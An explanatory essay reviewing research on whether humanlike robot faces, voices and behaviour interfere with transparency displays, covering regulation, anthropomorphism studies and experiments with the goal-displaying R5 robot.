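# Does making an AI look humanlike undermine the value of showing how it works?

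## The question and how an experiment could answer it

People who work beside a robot or put questions to a chatbot often cannot tell what the machine is doing or why. Disclosure can help by showing or telling them about the machine's goals, internal state, reasoning or limits. Engineers and regulators mostly call this transparency. Many of these machines also have a humanlike design, with features such as a face, body, voice, name or first-person speech. Researchers in human-robot interaction have long suspected that disclosure and humanlike design conflict, because a face or a friendly voice may lead people to misread what is disclosed.

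Suppose a warehouse robot, a bare metal frame on wheels, has a screen on its chest that lists its current goals: fetch a box from shelf 14, keep clear of people, recharge when the battery runs low. A worker who reads the screen can predict where the robot will go next and see why it stopped when somebody walked past. The manufacturer then adds a head with eyes and a moving mouth, but changes nothing else. Does the worker still learn as much from the screen, or start to interpret "keep clear of people" as shyness?

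One machine of this kind is Apptronik's humanoid robot *Apollo 2*. Its product page lists an LED mouth, meant to make interactions feel more natural, and a chest display that shows status, battery level and task progress. The company presents both as ways of making the robot easier to understand. Fast Company Middle East reported that the earlier Apollo did not talk, but its chest screen showed a custom name along with the current task and battery level. The name gave an otherwise plain status panel a slightly humanlike feature.

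### Three things called transparency

The word "transparency" is too broad. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions that equate it with predictability, with the user's understanding of a robot's abilities and intent, and with giving explanations. For this question, it helps to distinguish between disclosing that a system is a machine, showing its goals and internal state while it operates, and explaining a particular decision.

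Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission (2026) lists avoiding overreliance as one purpose of this duty in its guidelines. Notice isn't required where it is obvious that the interaction is with an AI. Under the guidelines, this exception is easier to claim for a robot with visible mechanical parts and harder for one that closely imitates a living being. A lifelike robot therefore needs the notice more, but the guidelines don't settle whether the notice works as well on such a robot. A provider can also comply with a single sentence that reveals nothing about what the system is doing.

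Showing goals and internal state requires much more. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, proposed that users should be able to request an accurate account of a robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events. They thought it was not enough for a robot to raise an alert only when it detects its own abnormal behaviour, because it might not detect it. They favoured a diagram of the robot's plan in which each element blinks as the program calls it. Experimenters later used this kind of display with a small robot named R5.

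An explanation describes how a system reached one particular output. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) had a robot screen women for depression around childbirth and, in some versions, show on its display how it had reached its conclusion. With language models, the nearest equivalent is the reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), which is the text a model generates before its final answer. Companies may instead show users a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace. A separate problem is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

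### A British rule, and why designers keep the face

The best-known rule that robots should be recognizable as machines comes from the United Kingdom. In September 2010, a retreat held by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart produced five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) state the fourth, which bans deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The principles are not law, and Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group had little guidance and no obligation to produce a document. BS 8611, the British standard on ethical robot design, nonetheless drew on them.

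The fourth principle allows humanlike robots. In their commentary, Boden and colleagues say a robot may give an impression of real intelligence, and that this is sometimes even desirable, provided that anyone who owns or meets it can find out what it really is. They want users to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggest bar codes or a public register. They also admit that this principle was the hardest to word. Theodorou and colleagues point out that online documentation would satisfy it, which leaves users to find the documents, read them and make sense of them. Even then, finding out what a robot really is protects people only if it changes how they see the robot, and rewording the principle cannot settle whether it does.

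Designers have reasons to keep a humanlike form. Zhong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which humanlike features generally increased liking, trust and acceptance. In Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), University of Glasgow researchers report that animal-like or anime-style faces and voices could maximise the emotional appeal of companion robots. Apptronik makes a more practical argument, that legs let a robot move through spaces built for people. Some designers may also fear that being open about the machine would reduce its appeal, and Theodorou and colleagues concede that more disclosure might make a companion or healthcare robot for children less useful. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) were more hopeful. They asserted that a robot can be openly a machine and still engage people emotionally, but this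 was a claim they hoped their research programme would support, not yet a finding.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues the opposite. He says that a robot's looks amount to a promise about its abilities and intelligence (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*).

### From the machine's design to the user's beliefs

If Brooks is right, the promise becomes part of the user's mental model, a person's working idea of what a machine does, why, and what it can and cannot do. According to Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, people make a first guess when they meet the machine and revise it as they use it. With robots, the first guess draws on their experience of other people. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) separates a functional understanding, of what a robot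 does, from a structural one, of how it works. The warehouse screen mainly supports functional understanding, since a worker could understand everything on it without knowing how the robot recognises a box.

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human mental capacities to a machine, and humanlike design can have only a small effect on it. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI adviser, which differed in photo, name and writing style, on about 1,250 people. Humanlike writing did most to make the adviser seem human, a photo added a little, and a human name had no effect by itself. The differences between versions accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's ratings. An experimenter who adds a face to a robot therefore still has to measure whether people attribute more of a mind to it.

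In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people expected more humanlike explanations from robots that looked more human, although such expectations were common even for the least humanlike ones. A humanlike appearance might therefore interfere with disclosure, because someone who expects to hear about wishes may mistake a list of goals for a list of wishes. But if a face makes people's first guess about the robot worse, they have more to learn from the screen, and the same words could teach them more on a humanlike robot than on a plain one. Both effects are plausible, and reasoning alone can't determine which is right.

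### What to measure

An experimenter has to decide what counts as successful disclosure. One measure is mental model accuracy, a score for how well a person's account of a machine matches its actual goals and behaviour. The experimenter asks what the machine was doing and why, then marks the answers against its program. The experimenter needs separate questions to measure belief that the machine has a mind, such as whether it feels or wants anything, and has to test reliance by observing what the person does.

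The standard for conduct is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Theodorou and colleagues describe something similar, which they call calibrated trust, where a user relies on a system within its capabilities and knows its limits. Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases in which the machine is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers eight of ten questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer also gets eight right, which looks like a good result, but catches neither error.

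These outcomes don't always occur together. The warehouse worker may know every goal on the list and also believe that the robot takes pride in its work. Another worker may be certain that the robot has no mind and still make a mistake by following its instructions. People can also feel informed when they aren't. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a scale of 26 agree-or-disagree statements that measures how transparent a robot seems, and a person can rate a robot highly on it while having a wrong account of the robot. Zhong and colleagues found something similar. Fuller disclosure made their robot seem clearer and its medical advice more persuasive, but participants' measured understanding of how it reached its decisions stayed low in every condition.

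Reliance can also stay about the same when understanding changes. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos in which a household health robot announces that it is time for the user's medication at 4 pm, while the user remembers 5 pm. In half the videos, the robot's script included an explanation with system records. The share of viewers who thought that someone else had most likely changed the robot's information was 5 percent without the explanation and 35 percent with it. Yet of those who picked one of the two times, 52 out of 83 chose the robot's time after the explanation and 61 out of 83 did without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. These counts measure how much people relied on the robot, but not how often they were right to, since that depends on which time was correct.

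The outcomes matter for safety because they affect human oversight, which is people's ability to notice a system's errors or unwanted behaviour and to correct or stop it. The AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, override its output and halt it. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. These duties are not yet binding. According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An overseer with an accurate mental model of a system has a better chance of noticing a fault, but still has to act on it.

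### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter builds four versions of the warehouse robot, plain or humanlike, each with or without the goal screen, and shows each version to a different group. Everyone then takes a test of mental model accuracy, scored from 0 to 10. The table gives two possible sets of results, using invented scores.

| Invented result | Robot | Without screen | With screen | Gain from screen |
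|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| A | Humanlike | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Plain | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| B | Humanlike | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

In result A, the screen adds 1.5 points for the plain robot but only 0.5 for the humanlike one, so the humanlike form reduces the benefit of disclosure by two thirds. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here the interaction is 1.5 minus 0.5, or 1 point. In result B, the humanlike form lowers the score by 1 point with or without the screen, and the screen adds 1.5 points for either robot, so the interaction is zero. A designer might still remove the face in result B because people understand the humanlike robot less well, but the face does not reduce the benefit of disclosure.

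Smaller experiments cannot tell these two cases apart. An experimenter who puts the screen on both robots gets 5.5 for the plain robot and 4.5 for the humanlike one in either case, and might well conclude that the face undermined the screen. Testing the screen on the plain robot alone shows a gain of 1.5 in either case. Testing it on the humanlike robot alone shows a gain of 0.5 or 1.5, but gives no other gain to compare it with. Only a study that includes all four combinations of robot and screen tests the question directly. Even then, scores without the screen must be well below 10, because a group that already scores near 10 can gain little, and this can produce an interaction that has nothing to do with faces.

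The screen also might not help people in the first place. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) found that a display of a robot's internal state, used alone, made people worse at explaining its errors, apparently because it gave them too much to look at. The display did help people detect errors when it was combined with an explanation of the robot's technical concepts.

Wang and colleagues crossed explanation with sociable behaviour, and their published counts allow the same subtraction. Among viewers who picked one of the two times, the explanation cut the share following the robot from 67.5 to 57.1 percent when the robot was curt, and from 79.1 to 68.3 percent when it greeted the user, showed empathy and gestured. These drops of 10.4 and 10.8 points resemble result B, but each group had only about 40 people. The margin of error on the difference between the drops is roughly 28 points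 in either direction, so a large interaction could still exist. The robot's face was also the same in all four videos, and Zhong and colleagues, who crossed disclosure with humanlike speech, used one Pepper robot throughout. Neither experiment therefore reproduces the warehouse case, where the body changes and the words on the screen stay fixed.

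## What a robot's appearance alone leads people to believe

Many experiments change a robot's face or body without telling people anything about its goals or reasoning. These experiments show what people assume about a robot before they read an explanation of how it works, but they can't test whether a face undermines that explanation. A worker who thinks the warehouse robot is a motorised cart will read its screen with different assumptions from one who thinks it is a sort of colleague.

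### Why people see minds in machines

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo propose three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things more than others. The first is the knowledge about humans that a thing brings to mind. People know a lot about themselves and very little about how a robot works, so they reason from what they know, especially when the robot looks or moves like a person. The second is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, called effectance motivation. Treating a machine as if it wanted things gives people a way to guess what it will do next. The third is the wish for company. Lonely people are more inclined to see their pets and gadgets as humanlike.

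Adding a face to a robot changes what knowledge people draw on when they think about it. Showing how the robot works mainly affects their wish to predict it, because it gives them another way to work out what it will do. The wish for company depends mostly on the user.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether unpredictability alone makes people see more of a mind in a machine. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal and either runs away or jumps on its owner when the owner presses snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which of these it did, and others read that it might do either. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average was 1.69 for gadgets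 that people believed they could predict and 2.02 for those they could not. Since the gadgets were otherwise the same, the description must have caused this small difference. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, which means that people who were asked to answer literally attributed very little mind to the gadgets.

In a final experiment, the same researchers reversed the question and found that anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. But someone who feels they understand a machine because they picture it as a person can still be wrong about what it will do.

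### Rival predictions about the screen

The theory gives reasons to expect a humanlike form to interfere with disclosure. One possibility is framing, where the face brings to mind knowledge about people and the worker mistakes "keep clear of people" for shyness. A simpler one is distraction, where the worker watches the eyes and reads less of the list.

Framing and distraction would produce different mistakes, so an experimenter could tell them apart. A distracted worker could not say which goals were on the screen, while a worker who framed the list in human terms could recite every goal but might wrongly predict that the robot will come closer once it gets to know people. Testing only recall of what was on the screen would not detect the second mistake.

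A humanlike form could also make people less interested in the screen. If anthropomorphising a robot makes it feel understandable, a worker who already feels at ease with it has less reason to read about it. Waytz and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their final experiment.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. If people anthropomorphise a machine partly because they have no better way to predict it, a good display gives them less reason to do so. Waytz and colleagues note in a footnote that when something brings another, more fitting concept to mind, people who want to understand it may use that concept instead. A list of goals that the robot visibly works through could supply such a concept. Similarly, young children anthropomorphise animals freely but do so less as they learn more about them.

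How much the screen would help on a humanlike robot depends on how the factors combine. If they add up, the screen will reduce belief in a mind by the same amount on a plain robot and a humanlike one, so there will be no interaction between screen and appearance. If the face keeps people comparing the robot with humans whatever the screen shows, the reduction will be smaller on the humanlike robot. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory. Not every display makes a robot more predictable, either. A list that reorders itself every second might make the robot look erratic, which, according to the theory, would make it seem to have more of a mind.

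Humanlike features can also disclose what a robot is about to do. If its eyes turn towards a shelf before it moves there, people can see where it is going without reading anything. This works only if the eyes follow the robot's actual plan. Eyes that moved at random to look friendly would mislead people, who would have no particular reason to doubt what they saw.

### The explanations people expect

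The best evidence on framing comes from *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, a study of what people think a robot would say about itself. Hana Kopecka and Jose Such showed each of 180 people living in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, chosen from a database that scores human-likeness from 0 to 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores about 10. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scores 97. The rest of the survey was the same for all three robots.

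Participants first wrote three words to describe the robot. They then read about ten household actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and for each one wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot. This produced 1,800 explanations, 600 for each robot.

Kopecka sorted the explanations by whether they referred to a mental capacity, and a second researcher independently sorted half of them, with good agreement. The mental capacities were thinking, desire, perception, feeling and choice. "The robot wants to look after the user's health" counted as desire, and "It saw creases in the fabric" counted as perception. Explanations counted as non-anthropomorphic if they cited an instruction from the user, the robot's programming, a regular event such as a mealtime, or a technical source such as a sensor.

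| | Toyota robot | Nao | Nadine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score | 9.85 | 45.92 | 96.95 |
| Explanations citing a mental capacity | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| Descriptive words for human traits (of 180) | 17 | 38 | 44 |
| Descriptive words for robotic traits (of 180) | 39 | 24 | 17 |
| Words such as "eerie" (of 180) | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Almost two thirds of the explanations that people expected from a machine with one arm and no human shape already cited a mental capacity. The share was only 10 percentage points higher for one of the most humanlike robots in existence, and most of the increase came between the Toyota robot and Nao.

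The coding rules account for part of the high starting point. "The fridge was empty" counted as perception, because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as desire. A status panel could display either sentence without anyone taking it as a claim about a mind. The 64 percent shows how often people described the robot as something that registers its surroundings and has aims, which is true of many machines. Kopecka and Such also note that they introduced every robot as autonomous, which may have suggested a mind on its own. They contrast their result with an earlier study that asked people directly whether robots had mental capacities, where people said yes only once a robot looked sufficiently human. People may attribute a mind without thinking about it but deny it when asked.

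The effect of appearance is also less certain than the table suggests. The correlation between human-likeness and the number of anthropomorphic explanations was 0.18, so appearance accounted for about 3 percent of the variation between participants. Kopecka and Such reported 20 correlations for the explanations and, because the study was exploratory, did not correct for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0025, and the lowest they found was 0.013. That may be too strict for the main comparison, which they set out to test, but the result needs to be replicated. The evidence for a change in how people described the robots is stronger, since several of those correlations were larger and had p-values below 0.001.

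Only four explanations referred to a feeling, and only two to a choice between alternatives. People expected robots to know, perceive and want things, but hardly ever to have emotions, even when the robot looked like Nadine. This somewhat weakens the worry that a worker will read shyness into "keep clear of people". However, Kopecka and Such asked people to write explanations, not to interpret ones on a display. A person who would never write "the robot was nervous" might still think it while watching a humanlike robot back away.

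### Consequences for anyone writing a robot's explanations

A designer can't stop people from describing a robot in mental terms just by giving it a plain body. If the designer wants people to think of a mechanism, the explanation has to name it. For example, "The floor sensor detected a spill" names the sensor, while "I noticed a spill" leaves the reader to imagine that the robot has eyes and pays attention. Participants sometimes named mechanisms themselves, mentioning sensors and scanning more often for the Toyota robot than for Nao or Nadine.

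Mechanical wording can also be more useful. "The robot wants to recharge" lets a worker predict that it will head for the charger, while "The robot recharges when its battery falls below 20 percent" also lets the worker predict when. Mental words like "wants" are still sometimes reasonable, because they are short and people already know how to use them. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they prefer or find most useful, and their study measured only what people expect.

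The more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to explain an action by saying that the user had asked for it. How often they expected it to mention its programming did not change. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to treat a humanlike robot as a tool that takes orders because they see it as a social being, or that its eeriness may put them off talking to it. Whatever the reason, people may be less likely to assume that a humanlike robot is following somebody's instruction. A warehouse robot with a face should therefore say who sent it to shelf 14, so that the worker knows whom to ask if the order looks wrong. Kopecka and Such also propose using less anthropomorphic explanations where a robot's looks lead people to overestimate it, but their study did not test whether that would work.

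### Faces and belief in a mind

Kopecka and Such inferred people's beliefs from sentences those people wrote about a photograph. In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) asked people directly about a robot's mind after they had met the robot. A wheeled Peoplebot with a screen took the blood pressure of thirty people, mostly in their early twenties, three times each. Across the three readings, the screen showed a realistic human face, the same face with silver skin and blank holes for eyes, and no face, in an order that varied from person to person.

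After each meeting, participants rated the robot's agency (its ability to think, communicate and recognise emotions) and its experience (its capacity for pleasure, pain and consciousness). Both ratings were higher when the robot had a human or silver face than when it had no face. They were also higher for the human face than for the silver one, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The data therefore support the claim that people attribute more mind to a robot with a face than to one without, but not Broadbent and colleagues' broader conclusion that people attribute more mind to a robot the more humanlike its face is.

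The faceless version's screen showed the words "healthcare robot" instead of a face. One participant called this version "more honest because there isn't a face". The experiment therefore compared a face with a label identifying the machine as a robot, and the label itself may have lowered the ratings. Adding a version with a blank screen, or one with the label under a face, would have separated the two effects.

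The researchers had also told participants that they wanted to find out which robot people preferred. Everyone then saw all three versions, which encourages people to look for differences and exaggerate them. Eighteen of the 30 preferred the human face, nine preferred no face and three preferred the silver face. Participants also found the silver face eerier than the human one. They saw more of a mind in the robot when it had a face, but rated it about equally trustworthy with or without one.

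In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) found that people anthropomorphised the less humanlike of two robots more, the opposite of what they had expected. They showed 99 American students a video of about three and a half minutes in which a robot demonstrated its abilities and chatted with a student about college football. The robot was either the more humanlike Nao or a PeopleBot, the same wheeled model that Broadbent and colleagues had used, with an identical script and voice. Participants then ranked 14 adjectives by how well they applied to the robot. Seven described humanlike traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", and seven described behaviour, such as "agile" and "energetic". The humanlike traits ranked higher for the PeopleBot than for Nao.

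Crowell and colleagues suggest that Nao, which is less than two feet tall, may have looked like a toy. The ranking method may also explain the result. Participants ranked 14 words, so moving one up pushed others down. If students ranked "agile" and "energetic" higher for Nao because it has arms and legs, then "thoughtful" and the other humanlike words had to drop, even if nobody thought Nao less thoughtful than the PeopleBot. The study's second measure avoids this problem because participants marked each adjective as true or false separately. On that measure, appearance had no reliable effect on the human adjectives, although Crowell and colleagues describe it in their discussion section as agreeing with the ranking. So the study gives good reason to doubt that a humanlike body always increases anthropomorphism, but only weak evidence that such a body reduces it.

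In the same experiment, half the students heard before the video that the robot acted on its own, and half heard that a person was controlling it from another room. Students who thought a person was controlling the robot ascribed more social traits to it, both friendly and rude. Crowell and colleagues think these students may have been describing the person. If so, telling people how a machine works can change whom they think they are judging, and a questionnaire about "the robot" will not detect the change. The effect did not seem to depend on which robot students saw, but there were only about 25 students for each combination of robot and description. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone understood the robot better.

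The results of individual experiments like these depend heavily on which robots the researchers chose. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Roesler and colleagues pooled 78 studies with around 6,000 participants and found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall. The benefit was consistent for social robots but not in other areas of use. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the meta-analysis helps explain why designers keep adding faces but is weak evidence about whether people know what a humanlike robot is doing.

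### What happens when an expressive robot makes mistakes

Behaviour can make a robot seem human even if its body stays the same. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people react when an expressive robot makes mistakes. Fifty men talked face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while half the men spoke, but kept still for the other half. A hidden operator controlled it in both cases, using the same scripted remarks.

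The men talked with Pepper about topics such as travel and then made decisions with it. In one task, they chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, they ranked five paintings and could change their ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

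The main result is that these errors in Pepper's reasons reduced both trust and influence, whether or not the robot gestured and nodded. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that Pepper's influence score, based on how far people changed their decisions to match its advice, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. This is roughly what appropriate reliance would require, although there is no correct ranking of the paintings to check it against.

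Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. According to Drexel University, trust dropped sharply for both versions. In their own summary, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), four of the researchers say that errors damaged trust in both groups and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. According to the journal article's abstract, however, expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. The evidence for this additional loss of trust comes largely from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns rather than test a prediction fixed in advance.

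In those analyses, activity in two regions at the front of the brain became more closely linked when the expressive robot made errors. One region helps people monitor uncertainty and broken norms, and the other helps them work out what somebody else intends. A closer link was associated with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, higher oxytocin with lower trust, and lower trust with less willingness to follow Pepper's advice. The researchers did not find this chain of associations with the motionless robot. They conclude that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's errors as technical faults.

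If this held up, it would directly support framing, because the same fault would mean different things to people depending on how the robot moved. But the evidence is indirect, because activity in a region that people use to think about intentions doesn't prove that they were thinking about intentions. Asking them what had gone wrong would have been more informative. With about 25 men in each group, an association could also appear in only one group by chance, so the two groups need a direct comparison. In the main experiment, the errors always came last, when people were also more tired. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses that varied the order, and describe the support from these as small but in the same direction.

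Pepper's body was the same in both groups, so the study tested movement and conversational signals, not a humanlike form. Those signals were also misleading. People nod and say "uh-huh" to show that they are following, but Pepper's nods didn't guarantee that it was, and in the third round it interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves. A nod that occurred only when the robot had successfully processed a sentence would have disclosed something useful about its state. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether designers should remove the nods or make them accurate.

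### Why the screen has to be part of the experiment

Even firm evidence that people start out understanding a humanlike robot less well would not show whether its face undermines a screen explaining how it works. Their scores before reading the screen would be the same whether it then corrected their extra mistakes or they misread it too.

First impressions may also fade. Broadbent and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected too much of a robot lowered their expectations after using it, and people who expected too little raised them. Most people in these experiments saw a picture, watched a short video or spent a single session with the robot. A warehouse worker would see the same machine every day, and might stop noticing its face while the goals on its screen were still useful.

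Most importantly, none of these studies checked people's accounts of the robot against what it was doing. Kopecka and Such could not have done so, because the household robots in their survey had never performed the actions. Researchers have made this comparison with a small working robot, first as a bare machine and later under a bee-shaped cover. Others have since run related experiments with humanlike chatbots.

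## Experiments that show the goals of a machine-looking robot

R5 is a small robot on tracks with its wires and circuit boards in plain view. Rob Wortham built it at the University of Bath to find out whether people understand a robot better when they can see its goals. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two experiments in which some observers saw a live display of those goals and others saw only the robot. The researchers were interested in people who come across a robot unprepared, not in trained operators. Because the experiments used only this machine-looking robot, they can't show whether a face would have reduced the benefit of the display.

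### How R5 chooses its actions

R5 searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Infrared sensors at its corners detect nearby obstacles. A moving head carries an ultrasonic rangefinder, which measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a heat sensor that can detect a human body. The control program has six goals, which Wortham and colleagues call drives. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the condition that allows it to take control.

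| Drive, highest priority first | Releaser | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed, R5 is close to an obstacle, and it is not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
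| Detect Human | R5 has moved far enough from its last confirmed human, something is close ahead, and the sensor picks up heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get a person to move in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Backs up a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, slowing and turning near obstacles |

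Suppose R5 is crossing its pen under Roam when it approaches a person's legs. The rangefinder registers something close ahead and the heat sensor responds, which releases Detect Human. Because this drive has a higher priority than Roam, it takes over, and R5 starts flashing its lights. If the person moves, the heat sensor responds again and R5 confirms the human. If a track jams against a bucket in the meantime, the motor current rises and Protect Motors interrupts the search.

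Sleep works slightly differently, because its priority starts very low and rises steadily until R5 has slept. R5 also has to be near an obstacle before it can shut down, so that nobody trips over it. None of the six drives makes a map, takes photographs or picks anything up, although many observers thought R5 was doing such things.

### How the display follows the program

While R5 runs, the program that selects its actions also reports when each part of the plan starts, succeeds or fails. R5 sends these reports over Wi-Fi to a computer, where software called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and highlights each drive as it runs. Because the highlighting comes from the control process itself, it shows what made the robot turn left without a second program having to guess. A language model's reasoning trace, by contrast, may not reflect what determined the answer.

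The display showed observers mainly the names of the robot's drives, because Wortham and colleagues hid the lower levels of the plan to keep the diagram readable. They also didn't explain the diagram, so an observer could see "Moving So Look" light up but had to work out what it meant and how it related to the robot's purpose.

### The experiments on video and in a science centre

In the video experiment, 45 people watched about five minutes of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the display, synchronised with the robot's behaviour. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to the number of programmers and the balance of men and women.

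The other experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the display during some periods and was off during others, so each visitor's group depended on when they arrived, and the researchers couldn't match the groups beforehand. The 27 visitors who saw the display were younger on average (40 against 48), and nine of them had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five of the other 28. These differences could have contributed a little to the result, but the video experiment, which used matched groups, produced almost the same gain.

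Both questionnaires asked people to describe in their own words what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher compared each answer with R5's actual drives and behaviour, scoring it 0 if wrong or missing, 1 if partly accurate and 2 if accurate. The researcher didn't know who had written each answer or whether that person had seen the display.

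| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence rating (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy by about 1.5 points out of six in both settings. The margin of error is roughly one point, so the display almost certainly helped, but the true gain could be as small as half a point. Scores also varied about 50 percent more among people who saw the display than among those who did not, which suggests that it helped some observers a lot and others very little.

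People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. Among those who watched the robot on video without the display, 68 percent said they understood what it was trying to do, but the group as a whole earned less than a third of the available marks. The display nearly doubled video viewers' accuracy without making them noticeably more likely to say they understood. Among people who saw the robot in person, the display raised both accuracy and the share who said they understood. Wortham and colleagues suggest that a robot's physical presence may make its purpose more confusing without a display and clearer with one, but they say this needs further testing.

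### What the accuracy score measured

Wortham and colleagues included the question about stopping to find out whether people had noticed R5 going to sleep, but many video viewers thought it was about the robot's brief pauses to scan the room. Only one person gave the intended answer, even though the display highlighted Sleep whenever R5 stood still with its lights off. The researchers dropped the question from the video scores, which left three questions and a maximum of six points.

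For the science centre, the researchers reworded the question to mention the lights going out. Six visitors then answered it correctly, and it was included in the analysis. Four questions worth two points each should have made the maximum score eight, but the published table still gives six. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since everyone answered the same questions, but it means that a score of 3.52 was 44 percent of the maximum rather than 59 percent.

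The three questions that counted in the video experiment also overlap. R5's task is to find people, its lights flash while it checks for one, and the researcher in the pen is the person it finds. Someone who read "Detect Human" on the screen at the right moment could make a good attempt at all three without understanding priorities or interruption. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect an informative label. Testing a third group with a fixed list of the six drives and no highlighting would have shown how much the live display added. None of the questions was about what R5 would do next, which is what a worker standing beside a robot most needs to know.

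The single marker is a smaller concern. Using one person kept the marking consistent, but without a second marker we can't tell how much the scores depended on that person's judgment. The marker might also have guessed who had seen the display, since people tend to repeat words they have just read. The researchers expected no special vocabulary, and they kept the marks coarse because they were looking for an effect on general understanding rather than small improvements.

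Some people misunderstood R5 badly even with its goals on the screen. In *What Does the Robot Think?*, an earlier report of the video experiment, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) quote viewers with technical degrees who had seen the display. One thought R5 was making a 3D map of the area and might then throw something into the bucket. Another said it was "aiming for the black spot in the picture", and a third thought it was trying to identify an abstract picture in the pen. These viewers seem to have built a story from the objects around the robot and what they already knew about robots. Their technical education may even have misled them, since someone who knows that many robots map rooms could sensibly guess that R5 was doing the same.

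All these accounts described R5's aims as more complicated than they were. A person who overestimates a robot like this might expect it to remember where they were standing, or to recognise that a bucket is in the wrong place. The display made such mistakes less common on average but did not eliminate them. It showed what R5 was doing at each moment, but not what it couldn't do.

### The muttering robot

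A screen is no use to someone who can't see it or has to keep watching the robot. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) instead had R5 speak its choices aloud as it made them. People who heard it understood the robot significantly better, and the improvement was comparable to that from the visual display. The speech had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot.

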